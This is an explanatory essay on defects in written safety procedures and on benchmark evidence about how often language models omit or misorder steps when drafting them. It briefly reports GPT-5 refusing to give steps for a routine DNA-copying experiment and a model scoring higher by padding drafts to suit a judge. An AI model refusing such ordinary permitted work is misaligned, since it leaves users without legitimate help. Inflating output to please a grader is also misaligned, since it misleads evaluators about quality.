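Longford and Bayer illustrate five common defects in procedures. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which 11 people died when an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, illustrates the sixth, a step in the wrong order. Before leaving the well, the crew had to set a cement plug in it. BP's plan had them first replace heavy drilling mud with much lighter seawater, although the weight of the mud was helping to hold back the oil and gas. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US commission that investigated the disaster, criticised this sequence, among many other failures.

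| Defect | Real instance | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Bayer: no test of the liquid entering the treater | Assume that the liquid is normal |
| Missing limit or value | Bayer: no solvent amounts for the new control system | Guess or convert |
| Wrong order | Deepwater Horizon: seawater in before the cement plug | Give up a safeguard too early |
| Ambiguous wording | Bayer: a checklist asking whether procedures "adequately" covered the changes | Decide what "adequately" means |
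| No instruction for abnormal conditions | Longford: nothing on the loss of lean oil | Improvise |
| Mismatch with the equipment | Bayer: a procedure written for the old control system | Translate while working |

The categories overlap. Longford's gap was also a missing step, and Bayer's missing values resulted from the mismatch with the new control system. The distinction is still useful to a reviewer because different defects require different checks. A reviewer can find a vague word like "adequately" by reading the procedure, but has to compare the procedure with the machine to find a mismatch.

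The ambiguous wording in the table comes from Bayer's review before the restart. The reviewers answered "yes" to the question about procedures, though nobody had finished revising the procedures for the new control system. The CSB criticised the review, not the wording, but a question about whether the procedure contained the new system's settings would have been harder to answer wrongly.

Johnson, Morais and Patelli's *Identifying Ambiguity And Potential Violations In Standard Operating Procedures* lists seven kinds of ambiguity. A word may have two meanings, or a sentence two possible structures. The text may be unclear about timing, quantities, the condition that triggers an action or how far a task extends, or it may use an undefined abbreviation. *Avoid the Next Disaster with Smarter Operating Procedures*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, gives simple fixes for vague instructions.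 An instruction to open a valve "slowly" can become two turns every three minutes, and a tank level "above 30%" can become 30–40%, which adds the missing upper limit.

Vague instructions also slow people down, and time can be short in an emergency. *Comparative Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures Across Safety-Critical Domains*, the study of airline, airlock and car procedures, found ambiguous cues in 15–48% of steps. It counts a procedure as failed when the operator needs more time to finish it than the situation allows, so an unclear cue can cause a failure even if the operator eventually interprets it correctly.

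The same study covered checks that should follow a wait, such as confirming that a valve has finished moving. According to its abstract, 70% of the airline steps involving a wait lacked this check, but according to its results section, 71–76% included it. The abstract's figure is probably reversed, which would still leave about a quarter of those steps without a check.

Missing instructions for abnormal conditions may be the hardest defect to avoid, because the author has to imagine what could go wrong. After a waste tank exploded at a Bayer plant in West Virginia, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the company revise its procedures to cover every operating mode, including temporary and emergency operations (*Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion*).

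### The steps that people forget

A worker can leave out a step in a written procedure, or remember a step that the procedure omits. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002) that some steps have features that make them easy to forget, so an analyst can predict many omissions.

Reason's main example was photocopying, where the most common omission was leaving the last page of the original under the lid. The user has to remove each earlier page to make room for the next one, but nothing follows the last page. The copy is already in the tray, so the job feels finished, and the lid hides the original.

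In industrial work too, people tend to skip steps that come after the main goal is achieved, such as removing tools or replacing a cap. They also tend to skip steps that the previous action does not prompt, that require them to remember a lot, that involve something out of sight, or that resemble a step they have just done. Interruptions make this worse because people may resume a task past the point where they stopped.

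A small study of pharmacists, *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, fits this account. Researchers worked through the dispensing task to predict what could go wrong. Omitted checks made up 21.5% of the predicted errors, and omitted actions another 17%. Focus groups blamed the omitted actions mainly on distractions such as a ringing telephone. The percentages are not based on counts of actual errors.

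Bleeding the accumulator on the hydraulic press from the earlier example has several of Reason's features. Locking the electrical disconnect doesn't remind the fitter to do it, the oil pressure shows only on a gauge, and the machine already seems dead. A fitter working from memory could easily forget this step, so it is the one the fitter most needs to find in the document. A human author who writes the procedure from memory may well forget it too, and then neither the document nor the fitter's memory includes the step.

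Reason's remedy was a reminder that catches the worker's attention close to the time and place of the action and makes clear what to do. At Longford, the start button for the lean oil pumps may have needed holding down until the oil was flowing, which could take some time if the pumps were full of vapour. The operators didn't know this, and Weiss thinks a notice beside the button would have helped.

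A reminder works best for people who have already learned the step. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* recommends checklists for slips and omissions, which happen when people do routine work automatically. It distinguishes these from mistakes, which often come from inexperience, poor training or misjudging the situation. Most of the people at Longford had never been taught that the cold vessel was dangerous. A line reading "Check GP905 temperature" would have helped them little unless it also gave the safe limit and what to do below it.

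### What happened to checklists in the cockpit

Pilots have used checklists for longer than people in most professions, and airlines train them to do so. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) studied how pilots used checklists in practice. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline without telling the crews what they were looking for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They began by studying the printed card, but decided that the more serious question was why some pilots misused the checklist or didn't use it at all.

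Two accidents had made the subject urgent. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed at Detroit in 1987, and Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988. Both crews had tried to take off without extending the wing flaps, and investigators named misuse of the checklist as a probable cause of each accident. The alarm that should have warned the crew also failed on both aircraft.

Degani and Wiener described two main ways of using a checklist. In the "challenge-response" method, pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to verify the most important items. In the "do-list" method, one pilot reads out each item and another carries it out. The do-list has no separate check afterwards, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence.

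A gap in the document matters much more with a do-list than with a challenge-response checklist. A pilot using challenge-response may have set the flaps before reading the card, even if a printer's error has dropped them from it. Most work instructions are do-lists, so an item missing from the page probably won't get done.

Putting everything on the list creates a different problem. Short-haul pilots may go through their checklists as many as ten times a day, and some respond to a long list by doing only what they call the "killer items". Airlines disagreed widely about how much to include. For the Boeing 757, one airline's checklist had 50 items between engine start and take-off, and another's had 13. One company's list for the DC-9, a short-haul jet, had 81 items for engine start, taxi and take-off, and pilots there were worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights.

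Degani and Wiener did not think the industry would ever agree on the right length for a checklist. A short list suits the way people work, but it is hard to defend after a crash involving something the airline left off. They noted that an airline's lawyers would always want to include a questionable item. The same incentive probably helps explain how a chemical plant ends up with 1,000 pages of procedures.

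### How often are procedures to blame?

Published figures measure different things. *Procedure management in refinery operations* (Cattarin, 2026) cites data that the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, collected from five refineries and petrochemical plants over three years. The consortium attributed $12 million in losses to procedure-related failures. The largest category, at 42.7%, was incomplete coverage, meaning that the procedure didn't address the situation the operator faced. Another 29% involved existing procedures that people did not follow.

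These figures are shares of procedure failures, not of all incidents, so they can't show how often a bad procedure contributes to an accident. The sample of five sites is also small, and Cattarin, who works for an industrial software company, reports the data second-hand. Still, the figures suggest that gaps like the one at Longford are at least as common as workers ignoring good instructions.

The best-known nuclear figure comes from an analysis of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. *Human Error* (Reason, 1990) reports that the analysts identified 387 root causes and classed about half of them as human performance problems. Of these, 43% were deficient procedures or documents, and 16% were failures to follow procedures. The close match with the refineries' 42.7% is a coincidence, because the nuclear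 figure is a share of human performance problems only. As a share of all root causes, it is a little over a fifth.

In aviation maintenance, a single percentage for the share of events involving poor procedures would be even less informative. Many airlines investigate maintenance mistakes with Boeing's Maintenance Error Decision Aid, a form that lets the investigator tick several contributing factors for one event. Faulty or confusing instructions can appear alongside fatigue, poor lighting and time pressure, so the percentages for all the factors can add up to well over 100%. If an analyst had to choose one main cause for each of the same events, the figure for procedures would be much lower.

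Even careful investigators may classify the same accident differently. They could attribute the Bayer accident to a procedure that nobody followed, which was CSB's main explanation, or to a procedure with a missing step and outdated values. They could attribute Longford to a missing instruction or to poor training. An organisation that wants to discipline someone may prefer the explanation "did not follow the procedure", which requires no change to the document.

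Degani and Wiener had access to an international database of 12,000 accident reports but decided against a statistical analysis because most of the reports described the outcome of the accident rather than the kind of checklist error that had contributed to it. They also had reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to a confidential NASA system. These gave much more detail about causes, but what pilots choose to report may not be typical.

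All of these counts also leave out events that nobody reports. On 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion at Longford, Gas Plant 1 lost its lean oil flow in much the same way. Less cold liquid was flowing that day, the operators shut the plant down in an orderly way, and the vessels never got cold enough to turn brittle. Esso's rules called for a report, but staff rarely reported a process upset unless it injured someone or damaged something. They did not report this one, so no one looked for the missing instruction.

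## How often do language models leave out a step or get one wrong, and why?

Accident records can't yet supply an error rate for procedures written by language models. The available figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In the largest relevant one, published in February 2026, about a third of the short everyday procedures written by the best model contained at least one critical failure. Nobody seems to have published a test in which models write standard operating procedures or lockout procedures for real machines and experts count the missing steps. The closest tests cover household how-tos, laboratory hazards, construction calculations and exercise plans, and most used models that stronger ones have since replaced.

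### Seven thousand everyday procedures

For How2Everything, Chang and colleagues collected 980,000 web tutorials on 14 topics, from food to industrial work, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extract each tutorial's goal and steps. They removed procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and those that depended on a particular product, person or website. About 351,000 remained. The test uses 7,000 of them, 500 per topic.

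For each task, a model receives the goal, a list of the tools, materials and people involved, and a number of steps. It must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence. Another language model, the judge, compares the result with the web version and lists any critical failures. The score is the share of procedures with none:

score = 100 × (procedures with no critical failure) ÷ (all procedures tested)

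A draft with one missing step therefore fails just as badly as a draft that is wrong throughout.

The table gives scores for three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open models. The open models' names include their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Procedures with no critical failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
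| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 30.2% |

GPT-5 failed on 32% of the tasks, but not all of those failures were omissions. Some were refusals, such as when GPT-5 declined to give steps for a routine DNA-copying experiment. Chang and colleagues list the main kinds of failure as missing actions, missing times or quantities, wrong values, unsafe or invalid actions, and contradictions between steps. They don't report how common each kind was, so the share of drafts with a missing step is unknown.

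Chang and colleagues also compared the judge with people, because what counts as critical is partly a matter of opinion. In early trials, many of the paid annotators either marked every difference from the web version as critical or missed plain failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers improved the training and kept the three annotators who did best on a short test. Agreement among annotators rose from 0.273 to 0.593 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is still below 0.667, often treated as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The judge agreed with the majority of the three on 80.5% of 200 procedures, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with one another.

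The judge's mistakes affect the headline figure. It caught 79.6% of the procedures that people had failed, but it also failed 18.6% of those that people had passed. If it was wrong equally often about GPT-5's drafts, the true failure rate *f* follows from

0.32 = 0.796 × *f* + 0.186 × (1 − *f*)

which gives about 22%. A stricter judge would push the figure the other way. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the judging, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering scored 20% instead of 39%. In a separate check on the commercial models, their ranking stayed the same whichever judge Chang and colleagues used, so the benchmark is better at comparing models than at giving an absolute rate. For GPT-5, a failure rate of between a fifth and a third is a reasonable reading, though a strict reviewer might find more.

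### The missing 30 days

The apartment sale from the first section shows how a draft can fail even when every step looks normal. In the web version, the seller sends every co-owner the conditions of sale, drawn up by a notary, and collects receipts. The seller then waits 30 days in case a co-owner wants to buy before selling to a third party.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the draft that left out the wait. Two of its five steps were to notify the co-owners, and the other three were to prepare the sale agreement, sign it and collect the paperwork. Each step is sensible, but a seller who followed them could sign before the co-owners' time had run out. The judge recorded two failures, the missing wait and the premature transfer, though the second is a consequence of the first.

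Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both passed. Each mentioned a waiting period set by law but didn't give its length. They could hardly have given it, because the task doesn't name a country and the 30 days presumably comes from one country's law. A seller who reads that there is a waiting period can still look up its length, but Gemini's version gives a seller no reason to look anything up.

The judge was less consistent about vagueness elsewhere. The web version of the DNA-copying experiment gave the temperatures, times and number of cycles for the machine that does the copying. Neither Gemini's draft nor Claude's gave a temperature for the machine, but the judge failed Gemini's, which called for a program "optimized for" the purpose, and passed Claude's, which called for "appropriate cycling conditions".

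### How far the scores apply to safety procedures

Some of the test's rules make the task easier than real drafting. The request in the hydraulic press example didn't mention the accumulator. A How2Everything task for the same job would have listed the bleed valve and the prop for the ram among the resources, which would have revealed both missing actions. The task also gives the right number of steps, which helps the model.

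Other rules make the task harder. A one-sentence step has little room for a pressure limit or a warning, and a model that uses one of its five steps on something unimportant has to leave out something else. The web versions average only 97 tokens, or roughly 75 words. A model free to write two pages might include more of what the reader needs, so it's unclear whether the scores are higher or lower than they would be in ordinary use.

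The web versions are a bigger problem, because the judge treats them as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of them as reasonable ways to reach the goal, but it had also extracted them. Chang and colleagues print an industrial example for waterproofing a basement. Its steps cover choosing products, confirming that the installers have training and having the manufacturer read the soil report, but they don't include preparing the wall or applying the membrane.

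Another printed example, for maintaining a pedestrian turnstile, has ten steps. The worker cuts off the power, opens the cover and later replaces any damaged wires in the power circuit. The steps don't include locking the switch or testing that the circuit is dead. The judge is instructed to rely on the goal and the web version and to use as little outside knowledge as possible, so a draft with the same dangerous gap would pass. A model that added the lock and the test would have to drop or merge other steps to stay at ten.

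The benchmark also can't measure how often models omit prohibitions or instructions for abnormal conditions, such as the loss of lean oil at Longford. Safety procedures depend on both, but when GPT-4.1 cleaned up the web versions, it rewrote or removed any step about what not to do and replaced "if this happens, do that" instructions with a single path.

Industrial procedures seem to be harder than most. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 25.8% on them, compared with 38.5% overall, its lowest score on any of the 14 topics. Its next lowest was on electronics and hardware. Chang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in the other models they analysed, including the commercial ones, even after allowing for the number of steps. Some of the difference may come from poor web versions, like the waterproofing one, that a competent draft would not match.

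The scores may also understate how often steps are in the wrong order. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026), a study of surgical plans, found that models acting as judges were good at detecting missing steps but often approved steps in an unsafe order. Following the steps in practice would settle such doubts, but even in laboratory science, model-written protocols are rarely tested experimentally, according to *PRISM* (2026). Chang and colleagues say that their score is no substitute for expert review or a real trial when safety is at stake.

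### Listing the hazards in a laboratory

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) tested whether models can spot hazards in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The models didn't write procedures, but a model that overlooks a hazard is unlikely to write the step that controls it.

The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, a model had to list common hazards, ways people might do the work wrongly, harm to the laboratory environment and the most likely accidents. It also had to predict what would happen if someone took a particular unsafe action. Experts prepared the answers with help from GPT-4o, and a judge model checked how many of the expected points each response covered.

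GPT-4o got 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, but the best of the 19 models at listing hazards, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 67.9%. A multiple-choice question gives the model the hazard to recognise, whereas a model that lists hazards or drafts a procedure has to come up with them itself. Models averaged 70% on common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, which is closer to what a work instruction has to prevent.

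Zhou and colleagues found that models often concentrate on one dramatic hazard and neglect others. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o's list of hazards included flammable vapours, open containers and faulty temperature control, all of which can lead to a fire. It missed burns from hot containers and the health effects of breathing the vapour. The list looks thorough despite these omissions because it has several entries.

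GPT-4o-mini ranked first partly because it tended to list more hazards and the scoring rewarded coverage. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, consistently beat it.

Zhou and colleagues also tried retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. The collection held authoritative safety guidance from bodies such as OSHA and the World Health Organization. Most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with RAG. They suspect that accurate but general passages distracted the models from details in the scenario, though they didn't test this explanation.

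*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that people should stop treating simple retrieval as a safety measure. It suggests having the model answer first, then retrieve documents and reconcile its answer with them. That seems sensible, but the result is probably weak evidence about the effect of giving a model the right manual. General guidance on stored energy might distract a model from the press the fitter is working on, whereas a hydraulic diagram of that press would supply the fact the model lacked.

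The models in this study are now old. The journal received the paper in May 2025, and one criticism in the commentary is that some of the models were already outdated at publication. Current models might well exceed 70%.

### Safety wording and safety content

A draft can contain many warnings and still omit the value or action that keeps someone safe. Two studies in other fields measured a similar problem.

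In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had models write small calculators for construction safety, such as one that works out whether a trench needs a shield against collapse. Vibe coding means having a model write software and using it without reading the code. The study used Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small, cheap models that many people could use for free. Each received the same 150 requests, written in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a construction worker. Another model checked the 450 resulting scripts against OSHA's construction rules. Two software developers also graded a sample of 90, and their grades mostly matched the model's.

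Only 210 of the 450 scripts, or 46.7%, had fully correct OSHA logic. None of the 66 scripts that crashed counted as correct, but a crash at least warns the user that something is wrong. It is more worrying that 174 of the 384 scripts that ran, or 45.3%, had faulty safety logic and gave no sign of it. One example in the scoring guide is a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of 2 where OSHA requires 4.

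Uddin also recorded whether each script gave a clear verdict, such as "SAFE: Proceed", instead of a bare number, and 308 of the 450 did. Even if all 66 crashed scripts were among them, at least 32 scripts that ran must have given a clear verdict based on wrong logic, and the real number is probably much higher. The scripts are calculators rather than procedures, but procedures contain the same kinds of limits and loads.

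*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) compares the wording and content of exercise plans written by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 20 plans for each of six people, 360 in all. The six included a cancer patient and someone with knee arthritis who was at risk of falling. Every plan mentioned contraindications, which are reasons not to do an exercise. Precautions, monitoring and warnings each appeared in 94% to 100% of each model's plans.

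For one of the patients, 17 of Gemini's 20 plans didn't describe the intensity of the resistance exercise clearly enough for Lee to class it as low, moderate or high. A patient could follow all the warnings in such a plan and still not know how hard to work. The other two models gave a usable intensity in every plan for the four patients with medical conditions. Gemini's 20 plans for this patient contained only five different texts, so most of the 17 failures were repeats.

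Lee's safety measure recorded whether warnings were present, but not whether they were right for the patient. An approver who checks only that a lockout procedure has a warnings section would be using much the same measure. The press draft could pass that check with a paragraph on eye protection and stored energy that never mentions the bleed valve.

*HARNESS* (2025) found a similar split in AI-written hazard reports for US Department of Energy work plans. The system searched records of past incidents before writing. GPT-4 scored 20 of the reports, giving them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness and 3 for how specific they were to the job. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 20 reports scored by one older model, but it fits the idea that looking things up prevents false statements better than it prevents omissions.

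### What newer models do

Later models probably make fewer errors on the How2Everything tasks. In tests by Chang and colleagues, scores generally rose with model size and amount of training. When they trained three small models to avoid the failures that the judge detected, each model's score also rose by more than 10 points.

There is less evidence on models from the second half of 2026, and none of it concerns drafting a workplace procedure from scratch. The closest test is *LabCompiler* (2026), published in October, which gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 faulty laboratory protocols and asked them to name the kind of fault and repair it. Without the paper's own software, the best scores were about 65% for naming faults and about 45 out of 100 for repairs. Language models again did most of the scoring, and repairing a faulty protocol is a different skill from writing one.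 But the repair scores should have been much higher if current models had become reliable judges of what a protocol needs.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested how well models carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The four models whose failures it examined more closely succeeded in between 12% and 59% of runs. In one common type of failure, a model never performed or mentioned a required step in any of its runs of a scenario. If models omit steps this consistently when they write procedures too, a second draft may have the same gap.

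Other studies list omissions among the typical errors but don't give rates. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) gave models a menu of standard laboratory operations and asked them to assemble an experiment. The models added needless steps, left out essential ones and put valid ones in the wrong order. Since the menu listed the operations, the models can't have left out steps merely because they didn't know an operation existed. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) lists a comparable error, output that lacked information from the source, in ten AI systems that read DNA-sequencing protocols.

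### Why steps go missing

**Missing facts about the site.** A model can't name a valve it has no information about. Researchers could usefully test whether it then asks, leaves a blank, writes something general or invents a detail. Uddin comes closest to testing this. The scripts contained invented values in 65% of cases when the request was in the style of a safety manager, 82% for a foreman and 87% for a worker. The worker-style requests deliberately left out important details. In one example, a user asks for a trench calculator without giving the soil type, and the model fills in "Type A", the most stable kind.

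Uddin instructed the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, so those percentages don't measure how often models invent facts without being told to. The paper also defines the measure in opposite ways in two places. Since all the models had the same instructions, the difference between the three styles still suggests that a vaguer request leads to more guesswork.

In *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to keep language models from guessing when they write assembly manuals. Their software takes part names, quantities and torque values from the engineering design and gives the model only the facts for one step at a time. The model may not add safety advice that isn't in the design record. They have shown the method working on one six-part assembly, so there is no error rate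 yet.

Their rule would stop a model from inventing a bleed valve for the hydraulic press. But if nobody had added the contractor's accumulator to the record, it would also stop the model from including the standard line about releasing stored energy.

**Knowledge missing from the source texts.** The airline procedures described earlier omitted almost half of their elements, which pilots were expected to know. A model trained on texts like these would presumably learn to leave out the same things, but this is largely untested. A proper test would be to train similar models on fuller and sparser versions of the same procedures and compare what they write.

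*Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (2026) offers indirect support. In the study, models turned a source procedure into a structured list that included the tools and objects involved. Everything they listed was correct, but they left out items, and the weakest result included only half of the objects. The study suggests that, without pictures, smaller models may struggle with objects that the source only implies.

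Language models can still make critical errors in a procedure when its full text was in their training data. Chang and colleagues gave two models extra training on a set of web pages and tested them on procedures from web pages. The larger model scored 33% on pages left out of that training, 39% on pages included once and 38% on pages included ten times. It could predict the text of the pages included ten times almost word for word, yet most of its procedures from them still contained a critical failure. Merely having a press manufacturer's manual in the training data may therefore do little to prevent errors.

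People often ask for short documents, which have less room for conditions and values. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of length on lists of hazards. Most models covered more of the expected hazards when they had to list five instead of three, and somewhat more when they had to list ten instead of five. The gain shrank as the lists grew, so a very long draft may take longer to read but cover little more.

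For procedures, the evidence is harder to interpret. In How2Everything, drafts that were longer than the web version tended to score better. But Chang and colleagues found that a rewrite meant to add words but no new information could also score better, so part of the effect comes from the judge favoring wordiness. When they trained a Qwen model to score well with the judge without limiting its length, its drafts grew to about one and a half times the length of the web versions and its score reached 67%, compared with 49% with a length limit. Some of that 18-point difference may reflect useful detail, but there's no way to tell how much.

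**Longer procedures are more likely to fail.** If each step had an independent 3% chance of a critical failure, a procedure of *n* steps would have a 0.97<sup>*n*</sup> chance of having none, which is 74% for ten steps and 40% for thirty. Real errors aren't independent, since one wrong assumption can spoil several steps, but longer procedures clearly do fail more often in the data.

Chang and colleagues measured how the odds of a clean procedure (the chance of a clean one divided by the chance of a failed one) change with the number of steps. After they adjusted for topic, wordiness and the number of resources, each extra step multiplied GPT-5's odds by 0.85 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.74. At GPT-5's rate, if 75% of five-step procedures were clean, about 36% of fifteen-step ones would be. The extra steps may not be the whole cause, because goals that need more steps are often harder in other ways.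 Many operating procedures are far longer than 15 steps, but the data don't support extending the calculation that far.

A model learns the format of a procedure well before it learns to write one that works. Chang and colleagues tested saved copies of the Olmo models from different points in training. About 5% of the way through the first stage, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 already wrote the requested number of steps about 98% of the time, but fewer than 20% of its procedures were free of critical failures. By the end of training, that share had more than doubled.

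In the most extreme case, the finished 7-billion-parameter version wrote the wrong number of steps in only 0.03% of its procedures and never repeated a step word for word, yet about 70% of the procedures contained a critical failure. Neat numbering is therefore almost no evidence that a model's draft is complete, though in a person's draft it may suggest that the author took care.

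## Are model-written procedures worse than those people write?

GPT-5 failed on nearly a third of the How2Everything tasks, but there is no human failure rate to compare that with. People write bad procedures too, as Longford and Bayer showed, but nobody seems to have published a test that counts the faults in people's and models' versions of the same workplace procedures. The nearest comparisons, from hospitals, suggest that a model working from a complete source, such as a recorded consultation, leaves things out about as often as a person does, or slightly more often. If the facts can only be found by inspecting the machine, a person who does so should do better, though nobody has measured this.

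### The case for model drafting

Supporters of model drafting compare the draft with the document now in force, which may be terrible, rather than with the best an expert could write. The Safety Mag's *The human-AI symphony* makes this argument for safety managers. Companies have thousands of procedures, many of them outdated or confusing, and fixing them would take a great many technical writers. One writer rewriting two procedures a week would need about 20 years to get through 2,000. Przekop (2025), a consultant to drug companies, points out that for five years the most common FDA inspection finding concerned procedures that were missing, badly written or not followed.

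Even a carefully maintained document can be written in a way that leads to errors. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has an online Injectable Medicines Guide, which nurses use to prepare and give more than 350 drugs. Jones, McGrogan and colleagues (2020), in *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, watched 273 nurses and midwives prepare a simulated infusion on their own wards. About half used the guide's current page. The others used a version with the same information, rewritten after three rounds of testing with nurses. Only 20% of those using the current page avoided every error related to the guide, compared with 48% of those using the rewritten one. At least one moderate or severe error of this kind occurred for 59% with the current page and 49% with the rewritten one, a difference that could be due to chance.

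Better writing therefore helps, but few organisations can test each page three times. A model could at least do the rewriting cheaply. The Safety Mag reports that one manufacturer saved 15 days of policy writing this way, and that a model found missing requirements on consulting workers that experienced safety staff had overlooked, but it gives no error counts. In a more careful study, *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), models turned food-safety law into structured test scenarios for software. The people who assessed the drafts rated them highly and thought they saved a lot of time, but the paper warns that omissions are more likely when the legal text is long or full of cross-references.

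### The case against

People who know a job sometimes include details nobody asked for. In *Human Evaluation of Procedural Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text* (2024), people and a model both broke written procedures into steps and equipment. The model followed its instructions and added only equipment the text implied. Some of the people also added timings, against the instructions, because they thought a reader would need them to do the job.

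The gap was larger in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, in which an expert group wrote a checklist on using AI to develop health guidelines. ChatGPT proposed 149 items. The group threw out 117, mostly because they had nothing to do with AI, revised 19 of the remaining 32, and added 14 of its own. The group had found no published checklist on the subject, so ChatGPT had no obvious text to imitate. The same is largely true of a model writing a procedure for a one-off machine.

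*Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared diagrams of business processes that models and human experts drew from written descriptions. Several models did better than the experts at using correct notation and making the diagrams easy to understand, but the experts were best at matching the meaning of the descriptions.

Some knowledge never reaches the model. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (2024) tested model-drafted replies to inquiries in the maritime industry. Many drafts were useful, but the study concluded that what experts had learned from experience would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, to build into the drafts.

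Opponents can also argue that writing a procedure helps people find hazards. Someone writing "block the ram" in the press procedure has to decide what to block it with, which probably means walking over to the press. While there, they may well ask what the steel bottle on the side is for, and so learn about the accumulator. A coordinator who receives a finished draft has less reason to visit the press.

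This is plausible but untested, and it only applies to authors who visit the machine. Many people write a procedure by changing the machine's name in an old one. Expertise can also cause omissions. Johnson and colleagues note that authors who know a task well may overlook how it appears to the operator. Someone using a model's draft can still visit the machine. The Safety Mag suggests recording a worker as they describe the job and giving the model the transcript, and an experienced fitter would probably mention the accumulator. But this only works if companies use some of the time they save to talk to fitters, and Purolea didn't take the time to read its documents.

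Replacing a bad procedure is risky. Workers often know what is wrong with the old one, and they may trust a clean new version more than they should. The old text may also contain a step that matters for reasons nobody wrote down, like the instruction in Longford's Red Book. An imperfect draft is therefore better than the old procedure only if it keeps such steps.

### Twenty medicine guidelines, rewritten by GPT-4

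The best test of what a model loses when it rewrites a procedure uses the same NHS guide. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones (2026) and two computer scientists had GPT-4 rewrite the guide's pages for 20 drugs. Jones, a pharmacist, also led the trial with nurses and sits on the guide's advisory board.

Each page had three versions. The first was the original from 2019. For the second, GPT-4 rewrote the original under instructions to make it clearer without changing the content. The third was the page in use in 2024, which human authors had revised using writing advice that the guide introduced in 2020. GPT-4's instructions drew on the same advice.

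Three intensive care pharmacists independently compared GPT-4's version with the original, without knowing which was which. They checked 153 subsections, on matters such as dilution, flushing and adverse effects, for clinically relevant changes.

| Type of change | Subsections flagged by at least one pharmacist | By one only | By two | By all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 (20%) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
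| Change of meaning | 18 (12%) | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Most subsections were intact, but a nurse uses the whole page, and at least one pharmacist flagged something on 18 of the 20 pages, all except those for levetiracetam and paracetamol. Some of these flags may reflect one reviewer's strictness, since a single pharmacist raised 36 of the 55. Others marked plainly dangerous errors. GPT-4 changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "mg/mL" to "mg". It sometimes dropped the contents of an entire subsection, including the one on what happens when a drug leaks out of the vein. It also weakened a safety warning, but it did not change any drug names.

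The researchers caused one of the most common omissions by misreading an earlier recommendation and telling GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags. Half of the 12 comments about omissions in the dilution subsections concerned the missing bag volume. A pharmacist editing by hand might have questioned that instruction.

GPT-4's rewriting introduced these faults and made the pages only slightly easier to read. Jones used the SMOG grade, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs. The mean was 12.3 for the originals, 12.0 for GPT-4's versions and 11.8 for the human revisions. GPT-4's improvement of 0.32 of a grade was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.55, P = .02), as was the human improvement of 0.46 (0.13 to 0.79, P = .03). GPT-4's versions and the human revisions did not differ significantly from each other (0.14, −0.18 to 0.45,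 P > .99). A second formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, showed no significant difference between the versions (P = .91). The pharmacists were somewhat more positive. They found GPT-4's page easier to understand than the original in 26 of 60 ratings, preferred the original in 11 and saw no difference in 23.

Jones concluded that authors should not use current models to modify clinical guidelines without carefully checking for omissions, additions and changes of meaning. That advice is sound, but the study can't show that GPT-4 is worse than a human editor, because the pharmacists didn't check the human revisions for lost content. Such a check would have been hard to interpret, since five years of new clinical advice may also have changed those pages.

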